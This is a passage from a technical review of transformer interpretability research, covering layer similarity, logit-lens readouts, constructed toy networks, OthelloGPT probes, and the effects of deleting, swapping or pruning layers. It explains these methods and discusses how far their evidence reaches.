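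If the updates share one covariance matrix across passages and are uncorrelated between layers, the CKA of layers i and j is i/j, the square of the cosine derived above. The sum in the denominator then equals the sum of i/j over all pairs of layers, divided by L. For a given j, the fractions 1/j, 2/j and so on up to (j - 1)/j add up to (j - 1)/2, and over all j they add up to L(L - 1)/4. The denominator is therefore 1 + (L - 1)/2, and

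D_eff = 2L / (L + 1)

This value is less than 2 however many layers the network has. For 32 layers it is 1.94, or about 6% of the layer count. When Gahtan and colleagues constructed 32 orthogonal states, D_eff was 99.6% of the layer count, but when they accumulated orthogonal updates, it never exceeded 5.6%.

Fifteen of the sixteen models fell below the reference, so their states were more alike than orthogonal updates would make them. The shortfall was 32 to 44% in five Qwen3.5 models, about 40% in three OLMo-2 models, 23 to 28% in five Pythia models, 24% in Llama-3.1-8B and 21% in Mistral-7B. Google's Gemma-3-12b was 18% above the reference.

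To find the cause, Gahtan and colleagues recalculated the reference using more of each model's measured properties. When they used the measured sizes of the updates, with or without the embedding, all sixteen models were still 17 to 77% below the reference. When they also added the average similarity between updates at each distance, every model was 3 to 89% above it. They conclude that correlated updates explain most of the gap.

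For Llama-3.1-8B, the reference value of D_eff is 1.94 with equal-sized updates, about 2.5 with the measured sizes, and about 1.06 with both the measured sizes and correlations. The actual value is 1.48. The correlations are more than strong enough to account for the shortfall, but average similarities do not predict the actual value well. The prediction is much closer for the four smaller Qwen3.5 models, within 3 to 9%.

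Correlated updates need not point in the same direction. CKA ignores sign, so a set of updates has a CKA of 1 with the same set after every update is reversed in direction. The high similarity that Gahtan and colleagues found between neighbouring updates is therefore consistent with the negative cosines in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. CKA also cannot replace the angles between neighbouring updates, which Liu and colleagues use to distinguish refinement from averaging.

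In the models with 7 billion or more parameters, D_eff was less than 5% of the layer count. Gahtan and colleagues reject the conclusion that these models waste most of their depth, because the ratio is tiny in any deep network that accumulates updates, even if every layer contributes something different. Within the Qwen3.5 family, models with lower ratios tended to score higher on MMLU (correlation -0.90), which is the opposite of what unused depth would suggest. However, there were only five models, and the larger ones tended to have lower ratios.

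### Untrained networks

A shortfall from the reference isn't evidence of learning either. Gahtan and colleagues repeated the measurement with random weights for nine of the models, and the ratio of D_eff to layer count changed by at most 0.018. For OLMo-2-7B, it was 0.037 with trained weights and 0.036 with random ones. This is probably because consecutive layers receive nearly the same input, and even random layers tend to turn similar inputs into similar outputs. Passages that receive similar updates from one layer therefore receive similar updates from the next.

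Training had a small effect on the ratio, but the direction varied between models. The ratio rose from 0.035 to 0.046 in Llama-3.1-8B and fell from 0.047 to 0.034 in Qwen3.5-4B. Gahtan and colleagues tried five sets of random weights for each of seven architectures, and the trained model's ratio was always outside the narrow range of the random ones.

They also tested whether the residual connection keeps the states alike. They trained a small 12-layer model on Shakespeare one character at a time, and carried less of the old state forward by multiplying the residual stream by a constant before each block added its output. A constant of 0.75 left the ratio almost unchanged, at 0.092 compared with 0.094 in the ordinary model. A constant of 0.25 made the states more distinct, raising the ratio to 0.268, but the model then learned little more than how common each character is.

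Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, used a similar control for the cosine similarity between hidden states at adjacent layers. They ran 150 short prompts through GPT-2 small, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5-1.5B. For GPT-2, they report cosines of 0.35 to 0.55 in the first quarter of the network, 0.70 to 0.85 in the middle half and 0.60 to 0.70 in the last quarter. Their control, which they call "random embeddings", randomised all the weights and gave cosines above 0.92 at every layer.

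If these figures are right, the architecture with random weights does not produce the three-phase pattern, so the pattern must depend on training. The control does not show that high similarity is a sign of learned computation, since the untrained networks had the highest similarity. It also does not identify what the trained layers do, because training could lower the cosine just by making updates longer. For example, an orthogonal update twice as long as the state it is added to gives a cosine of 0.45. The figures also need independent confirmation, because the caption to the paper's plot for ambiguous words attributes one of its ratios to "mock data".

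### Very large activations at the first token

Many models have constant entries at the first token that can distort all these scores. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few entries of the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest is about 2,600, while the median is 0.2. The large entries occupy two fixed dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appear abruptly in layer 2 and stay almost constant until layer 30. GPT-2 has them only at the first token.

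These activations are essential to the model but carry almost no information about the text. When Sun and colleagues set four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B, average accuracy on five tasks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their average values instead left accuracy at 68.94%. Because the same huge values sit in the same dimensions from layer to layer, the states at these positions have a cosine similarity close to 1 throughout the middle of the network, even if the layers change all the other entries. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that, after the layer where the activations appear, the first token's state points in almost the same direction for every input.

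The distortion also affects the score for a whole passage when the vectors are averaged over tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gahtan and colleagues measured a first-token vector about 310 times as long as a typical one. In an average over 512 tokens, it contributes a vector 0.6 times the typical length. The other 511 tokens together contribute only about 0.04 times the typical length if their directions are unrelated, and at most the full typical length if they all point the same way. The effect should be even stronger in short prompts like those Pandey and colleagues used, so their middle-layer cosines of 0.70 to 0.85 for GPT-2 are hard to explain.

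Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved a related result about the tokens within one text. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of the others. Then a single direction accounts for at least M/(M + R) of the total squared length. If the first vector is 100 times as long as each of 511 others, that share is at least 95%, even if the others are unrelated. To check that the large activations cause this concentration, they removed the first-layer MLP output that creates them in LLaMA3 8B. The first token's vector then stayed at most twice as long as the others, and the states no longer collapsed onto one direction.

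CKA subtracts the mean over passages, but this removes only the part of the hidden state that is the same for every passage. The largest activation in LLaMA2-7B still has a standard deviation of 141 between texts, about 700 times the median entry. A single direction with this much variation can dominate the CKA score. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) describes such a case in image classifiers, where many layers had high CKA because they shared one dominant direction of variation, caused by a few images with similar background colours.

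Gahtan and colleagues tested the influence of the first token in several ways, including leaving it out, scaling every token's vector to the same length before averaging, and removing the direction of greatest variation. Scaling the vectors moved Gemma-3-12b from 17% above the reference to 34% below it. Leaving out the first token moved Llama-3.1-8B from 24% below the reference to 41% below. All sixteen models were below the reference after scaling, and also after removing the direction of greatest variation.

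In Gemma and Llama, then, the first token had made the layers look less alike overall, probably because the large activations appear suddenly. They make the layers that contain them more similar to one another, but less similar to the layers before they appear and after they fade.

### Evidence beyond the baseline

The effect of addition can be separated exactly from the effect of the updates' directions. Let r be the sum of all updates after layer l, so that h_L = h_l + r. Then

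cos(h_l, h_L) = |h_l| / |h_L| + cos(h_l, r) × |r| / |h_L|

The ratio |h_l| / |h_L| is the similarity we would expect if the model's updates kept their actual sizes but were orthogonal. The remaining term is positive if the later layers together reinforce what is already in the stream, and negative if they cancel part of it. A rising curve can therefore be evidence about how the layers relate only where it differs from this ratio.

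Such a departure could still come from the architecture or from constant activations. It should therefore also differ from the departure in the same network with random weights, and it should remain after excluding the first token and any other position with massive activations.

A departure from the similarity expected of unrelated layers would be more informative if it varied with the task. Suppose that, for prompts of equal length, a model's updates after layer 20 extend the hidden state when the model copies a word but cancel part of it when the model adds two numbers. A constant component of the residual stream could not produce that difference, so the later layers would have to be responding to the content of the prompts. To find out whether the model's answers depend on this response, we would have to intervene on those layers' updates.

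## Can one layer do the decisive work while the readout changes smoothly?

Inferring distributed computation from gradual convergence assumes that when hidden states converge gradually, each layer does a small part of the computation. This can be false even when the readout changes perfectly smoothly. Three invented networks show how, and experiments on real models show how much this happens in practice.

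### Three constructed networks

The networks in this subsection are constructions, not measurements.

The scattered-jump network has 32 layers. For each token, a single layer computes the answer and writes all of it to the residual stream at once, but which layer does so varies at random from token to token. Suppose the KL divergence from the final prediction is 6 before that layer and 0 after it. After layer l, a fraction l/32 of the tokens have made the jump, so the average is

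mean KL = 6 × (1 - l/32)

The average divergence falls in a straight line, through 4.5 at layer 8, 3 at layer 16 and 1.5 at layer 24, although the divergence for any single token is only ever 6 or 0. Averaging would hide the jumps in an ablation experiment too. Skipping one layer would ruin about 3% of the predictions and leave the rest intact, so the average damage would be small and roughly equal for every layer. The work for each prediction is concentrated in one layer, but that layer differs between predictions, so over a whole text the work is spread evenly through the network.

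The slow-copy network also has 32 layers. Layer 5 computes the answer and writes it in a direction that has no effect on the logits. Layers 6 to 32 then each copy 1/27 of it into a direction that raises the answer's logit. The logit lens shows no change at layer 5, followed by 27 equal steps. This pattern is the same for every token, so examining tokens individually doesn't reveal layer 5's role. Skipping layer 5 removes the answer entirely, whereas skipping one of the copying layers removes only 3.7% of the logit that they add together. Patching a different answer into the stream just after layer 5 would make the later layers copy that one instead. The choice of answer is therefore concentrated in layer 5, even though the copying is distributed across the 27 layers after it.

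A tuned lens could translate the hidden direction, so its prediction would jump at layer 5. But it would miss an answer stored in a format that no affine map can translate.

The 21-layer hidden-chain network leads to the opposite mistake. Its prompt gives a digit and twenty operations, such as "add 4" or "multiply by 3", which the network must apply in order, keeping only the last digit each time. Each of the first twenty layers applies one operation and stores the result in a direction that has no effect on the logits. Layer 21 copies the final result into output format. Skipping any one of the first twenty layers would usually make the answer wrong, but the last layer appears to do all the work because the logit lens shows no progress until layer 21, when the complete answer appears.

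### Equal steps can look abrupt

The softmax function can also change the apparent shape of a computation. Suppose that only two tokens compete, and let m be the logit of the eventual winner minus the logit of its rival. The winner's probability is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^(-m))

If each of 32 layers adds 0.5 to this margin, it rises from -8 to 8:

| After layer | Margin | Probability of the winner | KL from the final prediction |
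|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | -8 | 0.03% | 8.0 |
| 8 | -4 | 1.8% | 4.0 |
| 12 | -2 | 12% | 2.1 |
| 16 | 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 20 | 2 | 88% | 0.12 |
| 24 | 4 | 98% | 0.02 |
| 32 | 8 | 99.97% | 0 |

Every layer contributes the same amount, but the probability makes layers 13 to 20 seem decisive. The KL divergence falls by more than 90% over the first sixteen layers, and the top token changes only once, at layer 17.

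With a full vocabulary, a token's logit can rise for many layers before its probability becomes visible on a plot. If 50,000 other tokens all have a logit of 0, raising one token's logit from 0 to 6 increases its probability from 0.002% to only 0.8%. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tracks the probability of a target word through 28 layers when a model has an instruction not to use it. The probability stays near zero through layers 0 to 21 and changes sharply in layers 22 to 27. The paper takes the near-zero values to mean that the model has not yet "decided", but the word's logit could have been rising steadily all along, or the lens could have failed in the early layers.

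In the runs where the model obeyed, the word's probability peaked around layer 25 and then fell. The later layers may have suppressed the word, but a peak could also appear if each token's logit changed by a constant amount per layer. Suppose one token's logit rises by 1 per layer and a rival's rises by 2 from a lower start. The first token's probability can rise as it gains on the rest of the vocabulary, then fall as the rival catches up. Plotting the logits would show whether the later layers lowered the word's logit.

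### When individual predictions settle

To avoid the averaging problem, researchers can follow one token at a time. A common summary is the settling layer, the earliest layer from which the top decoded token stays the same until the end. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2024) used the logit lens to study this settling, which it calls saturation, in the 48-layer GPT2-XL. In one text, the model predicted "artist" after both "wanted" and "the", but the prediction settled at layer 25 in one place and layer 40 in the other.

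A token can reach the top rank and then lose it, so the layer where it first ranks top may come before the settling layer. Gupta and colleagues therefore also plotted the last layer at which the token that finally ranked top crossed each rank threshold.

*Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) measured settling layers in six more recent models. If settling layers were uniformly random, as in the scattered-jump network, 25% of tokens would settle in the last quarter of the layers. More than half did in five of the six models; the exception was Llama-3.1-8B, at 33%. In gpt-oss-20B, 85% of tokens settled in the last quarter, and the median token settled 87% of the way through the network.

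The mean KL divergence still fell gradually with depth, so many decoded distributions were already approaching the final one before their top token stopped changing. If each token's divergence had fallen in a single step when its top token settled, and the steps were of similar size, about 85% of the starting divergence would have remained three quarters of the way through the network. The gradual decline suggests that gpt-oss-20B is not simply a scattered-jump network with late jumps.

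A definite settling layer also doesn't mean that the layer did something decisive. In the two-token example, the top token changes at layer 17 even though that layer adds no more than any other. With the same updates, a token that starts with a margin of -4 would take the lead eight layers sooner. So tokens can settle at many different layers because they start with different margins. A better test would measure the share of a token's total gain in margin that comes from its largest single-layer step. This share would be 100% in the scattered-jump network and about 3% with 32 equal steps.

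Lioubashevski and colleagues propose a more discrete process, in which the model first determines the top token, then the second, and so on. Among tokens whose top prediction settled within the first 85% of layers, they found that the highest-ranked candidates tended to settle in that order. A simple classifier could also identify from the hidden state which rank was still to be settled, with 91% accuracy against 20% by chance.

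However, they found a similar order in a GPT2-XL with random weights, where the classifier reached 86% accuracy against a chance level of 33%. A random network has not learned to choose a top token first, so a likelier explanation is that the gaps between neighbouring logits tend to be widest at the top of the ranking. In a bell-shaped distribution, the gap between first and second place is typically about twice the gap between second and third, so later updates change the lower places more easily. Part of the pattern would appear whatever the layers computed, as with similarity between hidden states.

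*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) uses a related measure to estimate how much "thinking effort" a token needs. It finds the layer where the decoded distribution comes close enough to the final one, as measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence. Tokens whose distributions settle beyond a chosen depth count as "deep-thinking" tokens.

A token may settle late because the computation is long or because the network is slow to deliver a result it already has. Suppose the margin in the slow-copy network rises from -8 after layer 5 to 8 after layer 32. The top token changes at layer 19, and its probability first exceeds 98% at layer 26. Under a 98% criterion, the token would settle in the last quarter of the network, although the model had found the answer at layer 5.

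### The same timing with most connections cut

Removing parts of a network and checking whether its convergence curve changes is one way to find out how much of the network the curve depends on. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using a copying task and five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again. The model had to continue with the target.

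They treated each model as a graph in which an edge carries one component's output to another component's input. To find the edges that matter, they proceeded as follows:

1. Make a corrupted prompt by replacing the repeated five words with random ones.
2. Replace the value that an edge carries with its value from the corrupted prompt.
3. Drop the edge from the circuit if the model's prediction barely changes, and continue with the remaining edges.

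The resulting circuits kept about 31% of the edges in the smallest model and 3% in the largest. In the full models, the logit-lens predictions converged between 61% and 90% of the way through the network. When only the circuit's edges carried values from the real prompt, the estimated convergence point moved by less than 5% of the network's depth, which is 1.2 layers in a 24-layer model.

The timing of convergence therefore doesn't show that most of the network's edges contribute to the answer. But a circuit with few edges may still cover many layers. In the largest model, the circuits included 44% of the attention heads, and 84% of the circuits' edges bypassed at least one layer. Edges outside the circuits still carried everything that the real and corrupted prompts had in common. The result holds for one narrow task and rules out only the idea that convergence on this task needs task-specific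 signals across most of the network's edges.

Makou and colleagues also found that predictions converged later when the prompts used rarer words. In the largest model, the difference between the rarest and most common of four frequency groups was about seven layers, or 28% of the depth. A tuned lens reduced this difference to 21%.

Makou and colleagues found no reliable evidence that the models use different mechanisms for rare and common words. Circuits extracted with one group of words worked largely as well on the others, and in the four larger models, swapping hidden states between groups made the output follow the swapped state at least 94% of the time. The two-token example suggests how one mechanism could make rare words converge later without a longer computation. If a rare word starts with a margin 3.5 lower than a common one, and every layer adds 0.5 to both, the rare word takes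 the lead seven layers after the common one does.

### Decodable, computed and used

Information about an answer can be decodable, computed and used at different layers. It is decodable at a layer if a chosen readout can recover it from the hidden state. It is computed once the model's own layers have put it into a form that later layers can use directly. It is used at a layer if changing it there changes the model's output.

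A readout can sometimes decode a result that the model hasn't computed yet, because the readout can do some of the computing itself, as a tuned lens can when it predicts the model's output from an earlier layer. A sufficiently powerful probe (a small model trained to predict some property from hidden states) could work out 21 from the hidden states for "4 + 17" before the model has added the numbers. Researchers therefore often prefer linear probes, which can compute less themselves but will miss a result stored in a nonlinear format.

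*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly notes that tokens decoded with the logit lens show at most what can be recovered from a state, not what the model uses. The slow-copy network computes the answer at layer 5 and uses it from layer 6, but the logit lens doesn't rank it first until layer 19.

Real models also contain readable answers that never reach the output. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) studied classification prompts in which the labels on the worked examples pull a model away from the right answer. In the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B, the correct answer was readable almost 100% of the time at layers 9 to 11 but never by layer 14. With control labels, it was still readable 49% of the time by that layer.

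The paper concludes that the model computes the right answer and later overrides it. Patching supports an override in the upper layers, with the largest single-layer effect at layer 14. The early readouts are weaker evidence that the model has computed the answer, since a lens biased towards the correct label could also score close to 100% with both kinds of prompt. The readout changed over four or five layers in Llama and more gradually in Pythia, so even similar overrides needn't change it at the same rate.

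Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, measured decodability and the movement of information separately. Their prompts told short family stories, such as "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth", and ended with "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". The model had to combine up to ten relations into one word. Using the logit lens, they found family words at the final position from about two thirds of the way through the network.

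The patching experiment changed one relation in a story, for example from "brother" to "father", and then restored a single hidden state to its value from the original story. If restoring the state at the changed word brings back the original answer, later positions have not yet received the information or will still read it from there. If restoring the state at the final position brings back the answer, the information has already reached that position.

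In several of the larger models, correct answers became decodable several layers later for longer stories. In the patching experiments, however, information generally left the changed word at an earlier layer when the story was longer, and on average it also began to reach the final position earlier. A later readout therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model started later. The comparison is imperfect because the patching experiments used simpler stories about siblings, and the earlier arrival did not recur with more varied relations.

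Curth and colleagues also found that accuracy fell sharply between the middle and last layers of Phi-4-Reasoning. For stories with ten relations, up to 50% of the answers were correct at intermediate layers, compared with 10% at the last layer, where the top token was often a blank to fill in. They suspect that this was partly because the prompts did not follow the format the model had learned in post-training.

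### Board states and moves in OthelloGPT

A game is a clearer test because researchers know exactly which intermediate facts a player needs. OthelloGPT is an eight-layer transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without being given the rules or shown a board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes to decode whether each of the 64 squares was empty, held a disc belonging to the player to move, or held an opponent's disc.

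The probes' accuracy rose smoothly from 90.9% at the first measured layer to 99.6% at the seventh. The curve depends heavily on the labels used for the discs. Linear probes trained to classify discs as black or white never exceeded about 75% accuracy, because the model encodes colours relative to the player whose turn it is. Most of the information was present throughout, but in a format that these probes could not decode.

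The same probes can also show a slow improvement when scored on individual squares and a much steeper one when scored on complete boards. If errors on different squares were independent, the chance of decoding all 64 correctly would be 0.2% at a per-square accuracy of 90.9%, 53% at 99%, and 77% at 99.6%.

One part of the board computation, telling empty squares from occupied ones, is strongly concentrated in the first layer's attention block. Nanda and colleagues found that a probe for this distinction was 76.8% accurate before the block and 98.9% accurate after it. Attention heads there pass on which moves players have already made, which helps identify the occupied squares because a square that has received a disc never becomes empty again. Most of the later improvement in the full board probes probably concerns who owns each disc, which can change with every move.

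To test whether the model uses the decoded board, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's directions to the residual stream at every layer so that it encoded a different board. They then compared the model's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board. When they flipped the colour of a disc, the average number of errors was 0.10, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. This shows that the model uses the decoded board, but not which layer uses it, because they intervened at every layer.

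Nanda and colleagues then compared the first layer at which all 64 squares were decodable with the first at which the output matrix gave only legal moves. Early in the game, the board usually became decodable first. From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes became readable before the complete board, and this happened more often as the game went on. Looser criteria for decoding the board gave similar results. Altering the model's representation of the board in late positions still changed the predicted moves to match, with 0.112 errors on average.

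They suggest that the model has several circuits, including simpler ones that find legal moves on a crowded board without working out every square. In that case, the order in which the moves and the board become decodable is weak evidence about whether the moves depend on the board. The final prediction can combine a shortcut that makes moves decodable early with a slower computation of the board.

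### A network trained to compose one step at a time

In *Training a Transformer to Compose One Step Per Layer*, Brendan Long (2026) tried to build the kind of step-by-step computation that gradual readouts might suggest. The task was to combine a sequence of symmetries of an equilateral triangle. The triangle has six symmetries, three rotations (counting the one that does nothing) and three reflections, and the result depends on the order in which they are combined. A model that works from left to right needs only a 36-entry table for each step, whereas memorising every sequence of six symmetries would require 46,656 entries.

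Long compared two eight-layer transformers that both learned the task. Long trained model A first on only the final answer and then on every token in the sequence, and trained model B on every token from the start. Long then applied the logit lens at each position where a running result should appear. In model A, the six successive results appeared at layers 1, 1, 3, 4, 4 and 5, although the second was barely above chance. In model B, no intermediate result rose above chance, and the final answer began to appear at layer 3.

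An intervention supported this difference. For each intermediate position, Long identified the last layer at which a sequential method would need the state, and set the state to zero at that layer. This destroyed model A's accuracy but not model B's. Setting the states to zero only after that layer left both models at about 100% accuracy, so any information still decodable there was no longer needed.

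A lens applied only at the final position would have shown an answer forming somewhat later in model A than in model B, but it would not have shown the chain of results at earlier positions that model A's answer depended on.

However, we can't infer the whole algorithm from the known structure of the task. Long suspects that model A combined some steps, and found that the outcome of training varied with the random starting weights. Model B cannot have applied six steps one after another in three layers, but it didn't have to memorise the full table. The symmetries can be grouped in any way without changing the result, as long as their order stays the same, so a network can combine six of them in three rounds by combining neighbouring pairs in parallel and then combining the results.

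## What happens when layers are skipped, swapped or removed?

If a few layers determined most predictions, removing one of them should ruin those predictions, while removing any other layer should have little effect. Researchers have tested this by deleting, reordering and merging layers in trained models. Most models keep working when they lose a single middle layer, and some keep working when they lose many. This robustness could mean that the computation is spread over the layers, as many readers infer, but a layer can also be dispensable for other reasons.

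### Deleting and swapping single layers

Lad and colleagues skipped each layer in turn in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, which have between 12 and 48 layers. Separately, they swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. They ran the altered models on a million tokens of varied text and compared the predictions with those of the intact models. Without retraining, the altered models gave the same top token as the intact ones 72 to 95% of the time, except when the change was at the ends of the network. Models from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.2 and Phi families showed a similar pattern by depth on three benchmarks.

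These figures roughly indicate how many layers an individual prediction depends on. If each deletion from a 32-layer model changed between 5 and 28% of the top tokens, the top token at a given position would change, on average, in 1.6 to 9 of the 32 deletions. In the scattered-jump network described earlier, it would change in exactly one. Some of the changes in real models will involve two nearly tied tokens, whose order a slight disturbance can reverse.

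Deleting or swapping the first layer ruined every model's predictions and spread the probability thinly over many tokens. Lad and colleagues regard this layer as an extension of the embedding, because it converts each token's vector into the format that later layers use. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models, although GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions.

In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less damage than deleting one. Both layers still run after a swap, so their presence seems to matter more than their exact order. In Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL, Lad and colleagues compared the outputs of the MLP blocks before and after a swap. In much of the first half of the network, a block moved one place earlier produced an output closer to that of the block it replaced than to its own usual output. In the second half, the blocks' outputs changed little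 after a swap and were nearly at right angles to their neighbours' outputs. Neighbouring layers may therefore tolerate a swap in the first half because they do similar work, and in the second half because they do not depend much on each other.

### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues combined these results with other measurements to propose that a model works in four stages:

| Stage | Proposed work | Main evidence |
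|---|---|---|
| Detokenization (earliest layers) | Joins fragments into words and names | Attention goes mostly to nearby tokens, and deleting the first layer is catastrophic |
| Feature engineering (up to about the middle) | Builds up information about meaning | A linear probe for the sense of a word such as "bank" is most accurate near the middle, while logit-lens predictions are still uncertain |
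| Prediction ensembling (from about the middle) | Turns this information into candidate next tokens | Neurons that raise the logits of particular tokens become common, peaking about 85% of the way through |
| Residual sharpening (last layers) | Removes unlikely candidates | Neurons that lower the logits of particular tokens outnumber those that raise them, and MLP outputs grow longer |

The evidence for the later stages is partly causal. Lad and colleagues found that running a block of five layers twice made the final predictions more confident if the block came from the second half of the network. The evidence that neurons work as an ensemble is weaker. A linear classifier predicted whether the next token ended in "-ing" more accurately from a group of neurons than from any one of them. This shows that the neurons carry complementary information, but not that the model combines it as the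 classifier does.

Lad and colleagues caution that the boundaries between stages are approximate, that one layer may take part in several stages, and that individual tokens may not follow the average pattern. If the scheme is right, each kind of work is spread over several layers within a limited range of depths.

### Rearranging the middle layers

Swapping neighbours hardly tests whether the order of the stages matters, because the two layers usually belong to the same stage. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, rearranged longer stretches of layers. They worked mainly with the 32-layer Llama2-7B and with BERT-Large, a 24-layer model that reads text in both directions. They left the layers at both ends in place and varied how many of the middle layers they changed. These are the variants, from least to most harmful on typical benchmark scores:

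1. Run the middle layers in parallel on the same input, average their outputs, and feed the average back through them, three times in all.
2. Run them in a random order.
3. Run them in reverse order.
4. Run them in parallel once and average their outputs.
5. Skip them all.
6. Replace each of them with a copy of the centre layer.

Replacing the middle layers with copies of the centre layer quickly reduced performance to chance, so the middle layers are not interchangeable. Running them in the wrong order reduced performance less than skipping them, so a layer can still contribute when its input comes from a different layer than usual.

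When the middle layers run in a single parallel pass, none of them can use another's result. Performance still declined gradually on every benchmark except GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. Under most variants, scores fell fastest on GSM8K and on ARC, a set of science questions. We would expect this if these tasks depend more on composition.

Repeating the parallel pass could help for two reasons. It lets the layers build on one another's results, and it also increases the total update, which averaging makes smaller. If each layer's output includes the residual stream it received, averaging 12 outputs adds only a twelfth of the sum of their updates, and each further pass adds more. Sun and colleagues found that the best number of passes was roughly proportional to the number of parallel layers, which either reason could explain. Adding the full sum of the updates in a single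 pass would help to separate the two.

### Pruning half the layers

Removing layers permanently, or pruning them, makes a model cheaper to run. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, pruned models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters as follows:

1. Choose a number of layers, n, to remove.
2. For every block of n consecutive layers, measure the angle between the hidden state entering the block and the one leaving it, averaged over many texts.
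3. Remove the block with the smallest angle and connect the layers on either side.
4. If necessary, "heal" the model by fine-tuning it briefly on web text.

Accuracy on the MMLU exam questions stayed nearly flat as more layers were removed, then dropped abruptly to the 25% expected from guessing. The drop came after removing about 45 to 55% of the layers in Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in Qwen models. Healing delayed the drop only slightly.

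The missing layers contributed to prediction even where MMLU accuracy stayed flat. In the healed models, the error in predicting ordinary text rose steadily with every increase in pruning, with no jump where MMLU accuracy collapsed. On a multiple-choice test, the model only has to rank the right letter above three others, so accuracy can stay flat while the model gradually gets worse.

The angles between states do not identify idle layers either. The smallest angles were usually in the deeper part of the network, where the orthogonal updates described earlier would also produce them. With such updates, the cosine between the states before and after an eight-layer block is 0.71 if the block starts after layer 8 and 0.87 if it starts after layer 24, so the procedure would always choose the deepest block. In most of the real models, however, blocks that included the last layer had some of the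 largest angles, and Gromov and colleagues advise against removing that layer.

### Mathematics and other sensitive tasks

In Llama-2-70B, Gromov and colleagues found that scores on GSM8K and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, fell as soon as pruning began. Accuracy on MMLU had a flat stretch even when the model wrote out its reasoning first, so the need to generate a long answer probably doesn't explain why GSM8K was sensitive to pruning. They suggest that the deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for stored knowledge.

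However, the benchmarks do not divide neatly into these two kinds. Sun and colleagues classed HellaSwag as a task about meaning, less dependent on layer order than reasoning tasks. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found that removing layers from Llama-3.1-8B affected a maths benchmark over a wider range of depths than it affected HellaSwag.

Removing even one layer can seriously damage a model's performance. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) deleted single layers from Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Some deletions sharply reduced scores on GSM8K or on a programming benchmark, while summarisation was mostly stable. The most damaging layers to delete differed between models and tasks. Some deletions also caused errors in simple sums where only the first token of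 the answer counted, so the damage did not depend on generating long text.

*When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) tested two models trained to reason at length, s1.1-7B and Qwen3-8B. Such models normally answer more accurately when they can write more reasoning first. Removing two or three layers eliminated this benefit and sharply reduced their performance.

### Why robustness does not imply distribution

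If removing a layer does no harm, the layer may be idle, it may duplicate another layer's work, or a later layer may make up for its loss. Suppose the right answer starts 4 logits behind its rival, a margin of −4, and a network answers correctly if the final margin is above 0. The table gives the final margin in four networks constructed to show the difference.

| Network | Intact | Without layer 10 | Without layer 14 | Without both |
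|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle: layer 5 adds 6, and layers 10 and 14 add nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Redundant: layers 10 and 14 each add 6 | 8 | 2 | 2 | -4 |
| Repaired: layer 10 adds 6, and layer 14 adds 6 only if layer 10 has not | 2 | 2 | 2 | -4 |
| Serial chain: layer 14 adds 6, but only by using a result from layer 10 | 2 | -4 | -4 | -4 |

In the redundant network, removing either layer 10 or layer 14 doesn't reduce accuracy, but removing both makes the answer wrong. A test that removes one layer at a time and records only whether the answer is right cannot distinguish this network from the idle or repaired one. Only in the redundant network do both layers contribute to the answer when no layer is removed. In the repaired network, layer 14 adds nothing unless layer 10 fails, so the computation is normally concentrated in layer 10.

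The serial chain leads to the opposite mistake, which is to take distributed computation for concentrated computation. Its computation is distributed across two layers, but removing either one makes the answer wrong. The same is true of the hidden-chain network, which uses every layer. The sharp drops on GSM8K could therefore come from either concentrated computation or a chain that runs through many layers. To test more directly whether later layers depend on earlier ones, Csordás and colleagues measured how skipping one layer changes later layers' updates.

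Removing layers together also helps, particularly if we record margins and not just right answers. In the repaired network, removing both layers lowers the margin by 6, although removing either one alone doesn't lower it. In the redundant network, the joint drop of 12 equals the sum of the separate drops. In the chain, the joint drop of 6 is only half the sum of the separate drops, because the first removal already breaks the mechanism.

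Gromov and colleagues removed many layers together, so the removed layers cannot merely have been backups for one another. But the remaining layers could still have duplicated or replaced some of what the removed layers computed.

### Self-repair

Later components often do compensate for a missing one. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured the importance of each layer's attention block in two ways:

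- The direct effect is the amount that the block's own output adds to the logit of the model's top token.
- The total effect is the change in that logit when the block's output is replaced with its output on another prompt, and all later layers respond to the replacement.

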